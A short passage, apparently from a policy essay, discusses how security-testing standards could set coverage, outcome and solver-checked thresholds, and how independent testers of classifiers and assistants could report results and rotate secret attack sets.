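The objections are strongest against coverage thresholds, since no study shows what level of coverage makes undiscovered vulnerabilities rare. They are weaker against outcome thresholds, and they hardly apply to rules that a solver can check, for which a standard could reasonably require a proof of every stated access property. For attacks on a classifier or an assistant, a standard could set the confidence level, the minimum number of independent attempts and the information to report. Regulators could then set the acceptable success rate for each use, and independent testers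 could keep part of the attack set secret and replace it regularly. Results would become somewhat less comparable each time the attacks changed, so the testers would have to run both the old and new sets on the same systems before switching.
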